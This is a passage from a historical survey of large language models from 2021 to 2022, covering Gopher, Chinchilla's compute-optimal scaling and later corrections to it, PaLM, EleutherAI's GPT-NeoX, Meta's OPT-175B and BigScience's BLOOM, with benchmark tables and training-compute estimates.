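Rae and colleagues evaluated Gopher on 152 tasks, 124 of which had published results from other language models, including GPT-3, Jurassic-1 and Megatron-Turing NLG. Gopher beat the best earlier result on 100 of those 124, or 81%. That percentage depends heavily on what counts as a task. MMLU's 57 subjects each count as one, and another 62 tasks come from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests by many contributors, so these two sources supply more than three-quarters of the 152. Gopher set a record on only 11 of the 19 collections of text that the models had to predict.

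Its most striking single result was on RACE-h, a reading test from English exams for high-school students in which it scored 71.6%. Megatron-Turing NLG had scored 47.9% and GPT-3 46.8%. Part of that gap may come from the way DeepMind posed the questions, since Smith and colleagues pointed out that its prompt format was different from theirs and OpenAI's. On three tests of common sense the four models were almost level when they got no examples:

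| Test | GPT-3 | Jurassic-1 Jumbo | Gopher | Megatron-Turing NLG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (what happens next) | 78.9% | 79.3% | 79.2% | 80.2% |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 81.0% | 81.4% | 81.8% | 82.0% |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 70.2% | 68.9% | 70.2% | 73.0% |

Jurassic-1's scores come from AI21's own tests and the rest from Smith and colleagues, so differences of a point or so are not meaningful. All three newcomers can be said to have matched GPT-3 on tests like these. On MMLU, which depends much more on knowledge, Gopher scored 16 points higher than GPT-3.

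Better text and greater size could both explain Gopher's lead. To separate the two effects, Rae and colleagues compared Gopher with five smaller models, from 44 million to 7.1 billion parameters, trained on the same text for the same number of tokens. Gopher improved on the best of the smaller models by more than 25% on 79 of the 152 tasks, improved by less on another 57, and did the same or worse on the remaining 16. Size helped most with medicine, science, social science and the humanities. Accuracy in recognising figures of speech, for instance, rose from 16.8% to 52.7%.

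Size helped least in mathematics, logical reasoning and common sense, although the small models were already good at common sense and had less room to improve there. Gopher did worse than smaller models in abstract algebra and high-school mathematics. The fact-checking results suggest a reason, because larger models got better at telling true claims from false ones but not at telling false claims from claims that the evidence doesn't settle. Rae and colleagues took this to mean that the larger models knew more facts but didn't understand misinformation more deeply. They thought size alone was unlikely to bring a breakthrough in some kinds of mathematics and logic. Language models have since become very strong in mathematics, but their developers changed much more than the size.

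DeepMind gave no outsiders access to Gopher. In the model card, it listed its own researchers as the intended users and wrote, "We will not make this model available publicly." The company also did not release MassiveText or the software used to clean it. It did publish a long paper with the network's dimensions, the filtering rules and the training settings, much as OpenAI had for GPT-3. In early 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla outperformed Gopher with a quarter of the parameters.

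### Other builders, in English and other languages

Google also built large models outside DeepMind. *GLaM* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2021) presented a mixture-of-experts model with 1.2 trillion parameters. Every other layer has 64 alternative sub-networks, or "experts", and uses two of them for each token, so only 96.6 billion parameters are active at a time. The model averaged 68.1% on 29 tests with examples in the prompt, compared with GPT-3's 65.2%, and its training used about a third as much energy as GPT-3's. By C ≈ 6ND, counting only active parameters, training it on 600 billion tokens took slightly more arithmetic than training GPT-3, so newer chips and better software must explain much of the energy saving. Google trained LaMDA, a dense 137-billion-parameter model for conversation, on 1,024 of its own chips for 57.7 days (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022, *LaMDA*), and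 initially kept it private. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in early 2021. By December it had trained a 52-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens, with about 40% of GPT-3's training compute, and used it for the research in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). Two young companies, Cohere in Canada and Aleph Alpha in Germany, were developing language models to sell to businesses.

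Companies in China and South Korea built very large models for their own languages. By August 2021 the Chinese equipment maker Huawei and its research partners had PanGu-α, and the South Korean internet company Naver had HyperCLOVA. VentureBeat listed both as larger than Jurassic-1. The server maker Inspur followed with Yuan 1.0 and the search company Baidu with ERNIE 3.0 Titan, on which Baidu later based its chatbot Ernie Bot, according to the Computer History Museum's *Timeline of Major LLMs and LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024). The government-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had announced a still larger model, Wu Dao 2.0, in June 2021. It has 1.75 trillion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, so its size is not comparable with GPT-3's. Parameter counts alone do not establish that any of these models was as capable as GPT-3, and tests in Chinese or Korean are hard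 to compare with English ones. But organisations in at least two Asian countries were able to assemble the processors, text and engineers for such a project within about a year and a half of OpenAI's paper. Nearly all the developers of these early models were large technology companies or had state support, except AI21, which had a few dozen employees and rented its processors.

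## Chinchilla, PaLM and how best to spend training compute (2022)

GPT-3, Jurassic-1, Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG range from 175 to 530 billion parameters, yet their developers trained all four on 270 to 300 billion tokens. Companies with more compute built larger models but trained them on about the same amount of text. In March 2022 DeepMind published evidence that this was a mistake. It had trained a new model, Chinchilla, with about as much compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on nearly every test.

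### The case for size

The preference for large models had its scientific basis in the scaling laws that Kaplan and colleagues published in January 2020. A scaling law is an equation that researchers fit to many small training runs in order to predict the results of larger ones. With N for parameters, D for training tokens and C for compute, the best use of a growing budget was

N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27

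A developer with ten times the compute should therefore make the model 5.4 times larger and train it on only 1.9 times as much text.

Kaplan and colleagues argued that large models learn more from each token, and so reach a given loss on less text. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. In their view, training a small model until it stops improving wastes compute. They estimated that an efficient run stops while the loss is still about 10% above the level the model would eventually reach. Compared with training to within 2% of that level, reaching the same loss this way takes a model 2.7 times larger but 65% less compute.

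For as much compute as GPT-3 used, their equations call for at least 300 billion parameters and fewer than 200 billion tokens, so OpenAI built a smaller model and trained it on more text than the equations recommend. But the equations were fitted to models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size. Kaplan and colleagues also knew that the equations had to fail at some scale, because the recommended amount of text grows so slowly that the predicted loss eventually falls below the lowest loss achievable with that much text. They put this point at roughly 10⁴ petaFLOP/s-days, or 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, and warned that it could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. Microsoft and Nvidia used about that much compute to train Megatron-Turing NLG the following year.

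### DeepMind's 400 training runs

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked which combination of parameters and tokens gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the answer in three ways:

- **Training curves.** They trained models of up to 10 billion parameters, running each size four times with schedules of different lengths. At 1,500 levels of compute, they recorded which run had the lowest loss.
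- **Fixed budgets.** They set nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and spent each one on models of many sizes. A very small model has too few parameters, and a very large one uses up the budget before it has processed enough text. On a chart the losses form a valley, and the best size is at the bottom.
- **A formula.** They fitted one equation to the final losses of all the runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

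E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, since nobody can predict every next word. The middle term is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the last is the loss added by training on a limited amount of text.

| Estimate | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for tokens | With ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.27 | 5.4 times the parameters, 1.9 times the tokens |
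| Training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.2 times the parameters, 3.2 times the tokens |
| Fixed budgets | 0.49 | 0.51 | 3.1 times the parameters, 3.2 times the tokens |
| Formula | 0.46 | 0.54 | 2.9 times the parameters, 3.5 times the tokens |

All three estimates have parameters and tokens growing at about the same rate, so the ratio between them should stay roughly constant. The estimates based on training curves and fixed compute budgets put it at about 20 tokens per parameter. GPT-3 had 1.7, Gopher 1.1 and Megatron-Turing NLG 0.5. By the training-curve estimate, a model of GPT-3's size should have been trained on 3.7 trillion tokens, which would have taken 12 times the compute OpenAI used.

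Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the fixed-budget experiment on a different collection of web pages and on program code, and again found that model size and training data should grow at nearly the same rate. They also compared their scaling law with the older one at 10²¹ FLOP, where the older law predicted an optimal size of 4.7 billion parameters and theirs predicted 2.9 billion. They trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss.

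### Why the two studies disagreed

DeepMind's explanation concerned the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers usually raise it during a short warmup and then lower it gradually for the rest of training. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, and took many measurements partway through it. A model does worse in the middle of a long schedule than at the end of a short one, so Hoffmann and colleagues argued that the older study had underestimated how well short runs could perform.

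This sounds plausible, but it turned out to explain little of the gap. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, first reproduced the 2020 result with models of 5 to 901 million parameters and then changed the method step by step, over more than 900 training runs. On a large collection of web text, the exponent for parameters moved as follows:

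| Method | Exponent for parameters |
|---|---|
| Setup of 2020 | 0.84 |
| Counting the compute of the output layer | 0.71 |
| Shortening the warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Matching the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning batch size and related settings for each model size | 0.50 |

The output layer turns the model's internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out understates the compute by about 10% for the larger models in the experiment and by about 90% for the smallest. The warmup lasted 1.57 billion tokens, longer than some small models should have trained in total. The extra text made the best amount of text look too high at small budgets, so it seemed to grow too slowly as budgets rose. The batches of about half a million tokens were also too big for small models, which got only a few hundred updates. Kaplan and colleagues had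 noticed the batch problem and adjusted for it by calculation, so they published 0.73 instead of the 0.88 from their raw data. In the last step of the table, Porian and colleagues kept the learning rate constant after the warmup and still matched DeepMind's result, so the schedule cannot have been the main cause.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* attributes the discrepancy to a related choice, leaving the token tables out of the parameter count, combined with the small size of the models. The table is a negligible share of GPT-3's parameters, but it holds 16 million of the 44 million in the smallest model DeepMind used. Because leaving it out causes a large error in small models and almost none in big ones, it tilts the trend line. The tilt matters more the further the line is extended, and OpenAI had extended it more than a hundredfold.

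### Chinchilla against Gopher

DeepMind's estimates of the best model size for Gopher's compute budget ranged from 40 to 70 billion parameters. The team chose 70 billion for Chinchilla and trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens. Using C ≈ 6ND, its training compute was 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, compared with 5.0 × 10²³ for Gopher. DeepMind's more detailed counts for Gopher are 5.8 to 6.3 × 10²³, so the budgets were about equal. Chinchilla has 80 layers, like Gopher, but is half as wide, which cuts the parameters to roughly a quarter.

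| Test | GPT-3 | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 43.9% | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (average of 62 tasks) | – | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h (reading exams) | not comparable | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| TriviaQA (best score with examples) | 71.2% | 63.6% | 73.2% |
| LAMBADA (last word, no examples) | 76.2% | 74.5% | 77.4% |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks, no examples) | 81.0% | 81.8% | 81.8% |

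Chinchilla's MMLU score was already above the 63.4% that forecasters had expected for June 2023. The model beat Gopher in 51 of the 57 subjects, tied in two and lost in four: college mathematics, formal logic, econometrics and moral scenarios. Gains were largest on tests of knowledge and reading, but small on common sense, where the older models had scored nearly the same.

The comparison is imperfect. DeepMind also switched to a newer optimiser, the procedure that computes each update, and kept a more precise copy of the parameters during training. In a trial with a 680-million-parameter model, these changes alone gave a clear improvement. Chinchilla's larger training set may also have contained more of the test material, so Hoffmann and colleagues put less weight on its lead at predicting public texts. They also had only two large runs to compare. Still, Chinchilla led by 7 to 11 points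 on MMLU, BIG-bench and RACE-h despite being a quarter of the other model's size, and it's hard to see how an optimiser alone could account for that.

A smaller model also needs less memory and computation whenever someone runs or fine-tunes it. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, against 560 for Gopher, and needs about a quarter of the arithmetic to produce each token. But the developer has to find much more good text to train it on. DeepMind had enough in MassiveText, the collection it had built for Gopher, but trained on its web pages 1.24 times and its Wikipedia text 3.4 times.

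### What a GPT-3 equivalent should have cost

With DeepMind's formula, anyone can estimate how cheaply a developer could have matched GPT-3. The published version is

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, this gives

L = 1.69 + 0.061 + 0.251 = 2.00

The penalty for limited text is four times the penalty for limited parameters, so GPT-3 was short of text. To find the best balance, suppose the developer adds 1% to the parameters and removes 1% of the tokens, which leaves the compute unchanged. The parameter penalty then falls by 0.34% of itself and the text penalty rises by 0.28% of itself. At the optimum these changes cancel out:

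0.34 × (parameter penalty) = 0.28 × (text penalty)

A model that matches GPT-3 must have the same total penalty, 0.312. Splitting this in the right proportion gives 0.141 for parameters and 0.171 for text, and solving each term for its unknown gives

N = (406.4 / 0.141)^(1/0.34) ≈ 15 billion parameters

D = (410.7 / 0.171)^(1/0.28) ≈ 1.2 trillion tokens

Training this model would take 6ND ≈ 1.06 × 10²³ FLOP, a third of what OpenAI used. But it would have 79 tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 in DeepMind's other two estimates and in Chinchilla itself, so something was wrong with the formula.

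*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) identified two errors in DeepMind's fit. DeepMind had not published the data behind it, so Besiroglu's team recovered 240 of the training runs from a chart in DeepMind's paper, reading each model's size and compute from the position of a dot and its loss from the colour. The first error was that DeepMind had rounded the exponent for text from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the text penalty by about 13% at 10¹¹ tokens. The second was that the fitting software had stopped before it reached the best solution, because DeepMind's team had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. DeepMind's researchers confirmed this.

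The published margins of error had been another warning sign. DeepMind gave the exponent for parameters as between 0.454 and 0.455, a precision that by the estimate of Besiroglu and colleagues would have required some 600,000 training runs. Their own fit is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Repeating the calculation with each set of numbers gives quite different answers:

| Version of the formula | GPT-3's predicted loss | Cheapest equal model | Tokens per parameter | Compute (FLOP) | Saving over GPT-3 |
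|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 2.00 | 15 billion parameters, 1.18 trillion tokens | 79 | 1.06 × 10²³ | 3.0 times |
| Published, without rounding | 1.98 | 20 billion parameters, 1.06 trillion tokens | 52 | 1.31 × 10²³ | 2.4 times |
| Corrected | 2.01 | 41 billion parameters, 0.78 trillion tokens | 19 | 1.92 × 10²³ | 1.6 times |

The corrected formula agrees with DeepMind's other two estimates and should replace the published one. A better balance between model size and training text would have saved a GPT-3 imitator about 40% of the compute, but the project would still have been too large for a small laboratory. The smaller size probably mattered more. A model with 41 billion parameters fills 82 gigabytes, compared with 350 for GPT-3, so it fits on far fewer processors and is easier to split among them.

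These figures apply to DeepMind's text, tokens and network design, and models with equal loss can differ in ability. The corrected formula gives GPT-3 a loss of 2.01 and Gopher 2.00, yet Gopher scored 16 points higher on MMLU. Part of that lead must come from factors the formula omits, such as the choice of training text. A developer with better text than OpenAI's might therefore have matched GPT-3's test scores with less compute than the table suggests.

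### The 20-to-1 rule since 2022

Later work has mostly supported a constant ratio of tokens to parameters but agreed less on its value. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, noticed that the parameter counts in DeepMind's paper differ by up to 15.2% from those implied by the models' listed dimensions. They refitted the formula with three versions of the counts and got about 20 tokens per parameter each time. When they deliberately multiplied every count by the same factor, the ratio changed but stayed constant across compute budgets. Adding the same number to every count made the ratio drift as compute grew, much as omitting the token tables had done in 2020.

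Those tests reused DeepMind's runs, and the best ratio tends to be lower on other text. Porian and colleagues got 14 to 16 on web pages, and *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports 10 to 12 on two newer web collections, however the researchers selected pages. Text quality may be one reason, since Besiroglu and colleagues mention an earlier finding by the Chinese company DeepSeek that better text lowers the best ratio. The corrected formula is also statistically uncertain, and for runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more it is compatible with any ratio from 4 to 40.

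Few developers now aim for DeepMind's ratio. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, it shows only how to get the lowest training loss from a fixed training budget. A company that expects heavy use has reason to train a smaller model for longer, because each use will then cost less to run. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) extends this argument to systems that generate many answers to each question. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) collected published figures for 257 base models and found a median of 1,040 tokens per parameter among dense models with 1 to 10 billion parameters, about 50 times DeepMind's ratio.

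### PaLM: a large model with a very large budget

Google announced PaLM, short for Pathways Language Model, on 4 April 2022, days after DeepMind's paper came out. Training a model of this kind takes weeks, so Google must have settled on the size before then. PaLM is a dense model with 540 billion parameters, and Synced's *Google Trains a 540B Parameter Language Model With Pathways, Achieving 'Breakthrough Performance'* (2022) gives its training text as 780 billion tokens. That makes 1.4 tokens per parameter, fewer than GPT-3 had. Its training compute was

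6 × (540 × 10⁹) × (780 × 10⁹) = 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

or eight times GPT-3's and more than four times Chinchilla's.

Google trained PaLM on 6,144 of its TPU v4 chips. *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* (Narang and Chowdhery, 2022) reports that the run achieved 57.8% of the chips' peak speed, the highest share up to then for a language model of this scale. Megatron-Turing NLG had reached at most 40%. Google achieved this partly by changing the network so that each layer's attention and feed-forward steps run in parallel instead of one after the other. The chips were in two large clusters, each with a full copy of the model, and Google did not use the pipeline method that had left some of Microsoft and Nvidia's servers idle.

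When given examples in the prompt, PaLM beat the best earlier large models, including Chinchilla, on 28 of 29 English tests. It was also strong at programming, although code made up only 5% of its training text. On code tasks, PaLM matched a 12-billion-parameter version of Codex, OpenAI's model fine-tuned for programming, even though PaLM had trained on a fiftieth as much Python.

PaLM's results in mathematics were more surprising, since Gopher had gained little there from its size. PaLM solved 58% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. Children aged 9 to 12 solve about 60% of such problems on average. The previous best score by a model was 55%, from a GPT-3 that researchers had fine-tuned on 7,500 problems and combined with a calculator and a second model to check the answers. PaLM needed only eight examples in the prompt, which showed the intermediate steps as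 well as the answers, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. Narang and Chowdhery credited the combination of size and prompting, and suspected that splitting numbers into single digits also helped.

PaLM's lead over Chinchilla is consistent with DeepMind's finding, because Google used far more compute to train PaLM. The corrected formula predicts a loss of 1.95 for PaLM and 1.97 for Chinchilla. It also implies that a model with about 116 billion parameters, trained on 2.1 trillion tokens, would have matched PaLM's loss with about 40% less compute. DeepMind's MassiveText dataset, at 2.35 trillion tokens, was just large enough for such a run, and DeepMind and Google had the same parent company.

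### Who could use them

Nobody outside DeepMind could use Chinchilla. Its model card ruled out a public release, as Gopher's had. But Hoffmann and colleagues published the scaling results, the network's dimensions and the training settings, so any developer with enough compute and text could apply them to its own model.

Google also kept PaLM to itself at first. Almost a year later, on 14 March 2023, *PaLM API & MakerSuite* (Huffman and Woodward, 2023) announced an API that only selected developers could try. Google described the model they could use as "an efficient model" in terms of size and capabilities. It said other sizes would follow, but did not say that the 540-billion-parameter version would be among them. By the time Google opened the service more widely, as described in *PaLM API & MakerSuite moving into public preview*, it had replaced the original PaLM with PaLM 2.

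## Large models released for download, from GPT-J to BLOOM (2021 to 2022)

DeepMind and Google did not release Chinchilla or PaLM, but other groups were training large models in order to release the weights. The first was EleutherAI, a volunteer collective formed online in 2020. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) write in *BLOOM* that, until their own project began, EleutherAI was the only developer of large language models outside China that was not a company. EleutherAI's largest model had 20 billion parameters. In 2022 Meta, the BigScience workshop, the Russian company Yandex and Tsinghua University released models with 100 to 176 billion parameters. The terms ranged from almost no restrictions to research use by approved applicants only.

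### The Pile

OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training text, so the volunteers began by assembling their own. *The Pile* (2021) describes an English collection of 825 gibibytes from 22 sources, including 14 datasets that EleutherAI built for it. The sources include medical papers, court opinions, patents, program code, film subtitles, chat logs and emails from the energy company Enron. Filtered web pages from Common Crawl make up 18% of the mixture, compared with 60% of GPT-3's. Some sources are repeated, so a single pass through the Pile covers 1,254 gibibytes of text.

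EleutherAI trained models of GPT-2's size on the Pile and on two collections of web pages. The Pile models did significantly better in many domains. Some of that gain is expected, because a model trained on patents should predict patents better, but a general-purpose model needs that breadth.

Commercial developers also used the Pile. Microsoft and Nvidia took most of Megatron-Turing NLG's training text from it, and AI21 privately confirmed to EleutherAI that it had trained Jurassic-1 on the Pile. The EleutherAI volunteers who built the dataset could not get the weights of either model.

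### From GPT-Neo to GPT-NeoX-20B

EleutherAI released GPT-Neo, with up to 2.7 billion parameters, in March 2021. GPT-J-6B, by Ben Wang and Aran Komatsuzaki, followed in June with 6 billion. GPT-NeoX-20B came out in February 2022. In *GPT-NeoX-20B*, Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) wrote that they believed it was the largest dense model of its type that anyone could download.

EleutherAI relied on donated hardware. Google lent the chips for GPT-J, and the cloud company CoreWeave provided 96 of Nvidia's A100 processors for GPT-NeoX. That run took 1,830 hours, or 76 days, and processed about 472 billion tokens:

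6 × (20 × 10⁹) × (472 × 10⁹) = 5.7 × 10²² FLOP

This is less than a fifth of GPT-3's training compute.

The team lacked the resources to test many settings at full size, so it based its choices on OpenAI's paper. It used the batch size of the largest GPT-3 model and a learning rate between those OpenAI had published for its models with 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. Black and colleagues acknowledged that these settings were almost certainly not the best for their model, which differed from GPT-3 in its training text and parts of its design. The team built its training software on Nvidia's Megatron and Microsoft's DeepSpeed.

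One of those differences came from GPT-J, which, like PaLM, runs each layer's attention and feed-forward steps in parallel so that the processors exchange data less often. This raised training speed by 15% in Wang's software. GPT-NeoX also has single tokens for runs of up to 24 spaces, so it represents program code in fewer tokens. The team had meant each layer to have one shared normalisation step, but a programming oversight left it with two separate ones. They noticed too late to restart training, but small experiments suggested that the mistake made no difference.

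EleutherAI tested its models against those on OpenAI's API, without giving any of them examples:

| Test | GPT-J (6 billion) | OpenAI's Curie (about 6.7 billion) | GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | GPT-3 (175 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 68.3% | 69.3% | 72.0% | 75.2% |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 64.0% | 64.9% | 66.1% | 69.9% |
| ARC Challenge (hard school science) | 34.0% | 33.4% | 38.0% | 43.5% |
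| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 17.0% | 19.6% | 25.9% | 40.9% |
| Two-digit addition | 23.8% | 2.5% | 57.0% | 76.9% |

Curie is one of the smaller GPT-3 models, and outsiders estimated its size. These scores can be compared only within a row. Brown and colleagues reported 64.3% for GPT-3 on TriviaQA without examples, so EleutherAI's test software must pose or mark the questions differently.

GPT-J was about as good as the OpenAI model nearest to it in size. GPT-NeoX was better than both but well behind the full GPT-3, especially on addition and general knowledge. EleutherAI's models were unusually good at arithmetic for their size, which Black and colleagues attributed to the equations in the Pile. They warned against taking this as evidence of reasoning ability, because other researchers had found that GPT-J did best on calculations whose numbers were common in the Pile.

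Worked examples in the prompt also helped EleutherAI's models more than usual. Five examples raised GPT-NeoX's average by 6.0 points, compared with 1.8 for a 13-billion-parameter model that Meta had released a few months earlier. EleutherAI had no comparable average for GPT-3 because it could not afford to run the longer prompts through OpenAI's API.

EleutherAI released GPT-J and GPT-NeoX under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell them. GPT-NeoX could run on a single high-end workstation graphics card or two gaming cards. EleutherAI also published about 150 snapshots from GPT-NeoX's training so that researchers could study how a model's abilities develop.

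### EleutherAI's case for publishing

Developers who withheld their models usually cited the risk of misuse. Black and colleagues replied that outside researchers needed real models to study their dangers, and they could point to published research, made possible by earlier releases, on memorised training data and the inner workings of language models. They also found it odd that companies warning against public access kept using the models themselves. They thought governments and companies able to pay for training were far more likely to do large-scale harm than a random individual.

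That last comparison is weaker than it looks, because a public release reaches everyone, including the small minority who intend harm, so the typical individual is the wrong test. Black and colleagues argued more convincingly that GPT-NeoX would do little to speed up the leading laboratories, which already had stronger models. They thought the most valuable knowledge was that scaling up worked, which OpenAI had revealed in 2020. This argument applies only to models well behind the best, and they acknowledged that their case depended on the circumstances of this release.

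### OPT-175B, Meta's copy of GPT-3

Meta announced OPT on 3 May 2022. It was the first project that openly set out to reproduce GPT-3 at full size and reported success. Like GPT-3, the largest model in *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) had 96 layers, represented each token with 12,288 numbers, and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Meta trained it on newer processors than OpenAI had and estimated its carbon footprint at a seventh of GPT-3's.

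Meta had to use different text, so it combined part of the Pile with other existing datasets of Reddit conversations, news articles, stories and unpublished books. It kept only the longest chain of replies from each Reddit discussion and left out several parts of the Pile, some because they made small trial models unstable. After Meta removed duplicates, about 180 billion tokens remained, and the model went through them roughly 1.7 times during training.

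Meta also published the logbook kept by the engineers who took turns monitoring the training. According to *OPT-175B*, a page of notes on the logbook, it is 114 pages long, and training lasted from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022. Earlier papers had reported how much computing a successful run needs, but had left out most of what goes wrong during training.

The run used 992 A100s. When one fails, the whole job stops, because every processor holds part of the model or of the current batch. The software then has to reload the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and its training state, and repeat any work done since. Hardware failures forced the engineers to restart the job by hand at least 35 times, and each time they ran tests to find the faulty machines and took them out of service. Because the engineers replaced more than 100 machines in two months, Zhang and colleagues estimated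 that the job had also restarted automatically at least 70 times, which brings the total to nearly two interruptions a day.

According to the notes on the logbook, 52% to 59% of the time was spent on useful training. This rough estimate comes from dividing the total amount of arithmetic by the speed of the processors, which Meta reported as "up to" 147 teraFLOP/s each. If the average speed was lower, the share of time spent on useful training must have been higher.

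Failures during training have since become easier to handle. A talk on sam.onl (2026) compares OPT with Llama 3 405B, which Meta trained on about 16,000 newer processors. That run had 419 failures in 54 days, or about one every three hours, but software handled 99% of them. The failure rate per processor was less than a third of OPT's, if both teams counted failures the same way.

OPT's training was also unstable for reasons unrelated to broken hardware. The loss, which should fall steadily, sometimes shot up and did not come down again. Zhang and colleagues found two warning signs. The numbers in the network's last layer suddenly grew, and the factor used in loss scaling collapsed towards zero. Loss scaling is a precaution for training with 16-bit numbers, which processors handle fastest but which cannot represent very small values. Without it, tiny adjustments to the parameters would round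 to zero. The software multiplies the loss by a large factor before it computes the adjustments, then divides them by the same factor. If the multiplied values become too large to represent, it lowers the factor.

The usual remedy was to go back to a checkpoint from before the trouble, lower the learning rate and continue. The engineers chose checkpoints at which the scaling factor was still at least 1 and after which the numbers in the last layer would shrink. Early in the run they also tightened the limit on the size of a single update, from 1.0 to 0.3. They once switched to a simpler optimiser, but the model soon stopped improving and they switched back. These changes left the learning rate on a jagged, unplanned path. The team could not test which changes had helped without paying for more runs of the same size.

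### How close OPT came to GPT-3

Zhang and colleagues described OPT-175B as comparable to GPT-3. Its accuracy averaged about 2% lower across 14 language tests, excluding two that seemed to favour one of the models unfairly. OPT roughly matched GPT-3 on ten tests and did worse on a few, such as ARC Challenge. Both families of models gave erratic results on three tests, the smallest of which has only 56 questions. OPT fell somewhat further behind when the prompt contained examples.

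Training on Reddit text clearly affected OPT-175B. It produced more toxic text than GPT-3 or PaLM and showed a stronger preference for stereotypes in most categories. It was also better at recognising hate speech, scoring 0.81 against GPT-3's 0.67 in the most favourable set-up, where 1 is perfect. Meta had done nothing to reduce toxicity, because it wanted a replica of GPT-3.

People who used OPT-175B often complained that it was much worse than GPT-3 in practice, whatever the test scores. It tended to repeat itself, and when given an instruction, it was likely to write a dialogue that opened with that instruction. These are common faults of base models. By 2022, most people who used GPT-3 through the API were getting a version that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions, so they were comparing a base model with a tuned one.

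### The terms for OPT

Anyone could download the smaller OPT models, at first up to 30 billion parameters and later up to 66 billion. The largest was available only on request. In *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022), Zhang and colleagues at Meta AI invited applications from universities, governments, civil society and industrial research laboratories. The licence ruled out commercial use for every size. Meta said this was partly to prevent misuse, and Zhang and colleagues added that researchers should measure the limits of such models before companies deployed them widely.

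Meta AI's *Applications of Meta's OPT-175B* (2022) reports that by 26 July 2022 more than 4,500 people and institutions had applied for the weights, and Meta had approved 668 organisations in 49 countries. About 300 were universities and 80 were industrial laboratories. Staff checked every request by hand and gave priority to applicants with publications, an institutional email address and a detailed research plan. This system favoured established researchers over newcomers, but it still left hundreds of organisations with copies of the weights.

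Approved applicants could run the model on 16 of Nvidia's older V100 processors, a small fraction of the hardware used to train it. Meta also published its training code, which was useful to anyone building another model.

### BLOOM, a public project

BigScience, an open research collaboration, released BLOOM in July 2022. The collaboration began when GENCI, the French agency for high-performance computing, granted computing time on the Jean Zay supercomputer near Paris. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, formed the initial group with researchers in France. Over 1,200 people registered, and hundreds of them contributed directly to the results. Participants came from 38 countries, with the largest number from the United States, and included linguists, lawyers and philosophers as well as computer scientists.

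The participants divided into 30 working groups for tasks such as collecting data, designing the network and evaluating the results. Each group had chairs, and BigScience encouraged people to join more than one group so that information would spread. A shared ethical charter committed the project to diversity, openness and responsibility. The project was meant as an alternative to development inside a company, where, Le Scao and colleagues argued, a few people's choices shape many lives without consultation.

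They had also set out to correct the dominance of English. Their training collection, ROOTS, contains 1.61 terabytes of text from 498 datasets, in 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. English makes up about 30% of it, compared with 93% of the words in GPT-3's training text.

BLOOM has 176 billion parameters, nearly the same as GPT-3, but a different shape. With 70 layers and 14,336 numbers per token, the layers hold

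12 × 70 × 14,336² ≈ 172.6 billion parameters

The other 3.6 billion parameters are in the token table. It has about 250,000 entries, five times as many as GPT-3's, because it has to cover so many languages and scripts.

BigScience trained BLOOM on 366 billion tokens, using an estimated 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP (six per parameter per token), about a quarter more than GPT-3. Training took three and a half months on only 384 A100s. According to the comparison on sam.onl, the loss often spiked, as OPT's had, and the engineers relied on frequent checkpoints and an extra normalisation step after the embedding layer.

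### The dispute over BLOOM's licence

Anyone could download BLOOM without applying, and companies could build products on it. The licence, called the Responsible AI Licence or RAIL, instead prohibits particular uses. Among other things, users may not:

- break the law or exploit children
- spread false information in order to harm others
- pass off the model's text as written by a person
- make fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights
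- give medical advice or interpret medical results
- predict whether a person will commit a crime

Anyone who passes on BLOOM, or a model made from it, has to impose the same restrictions on the next user.

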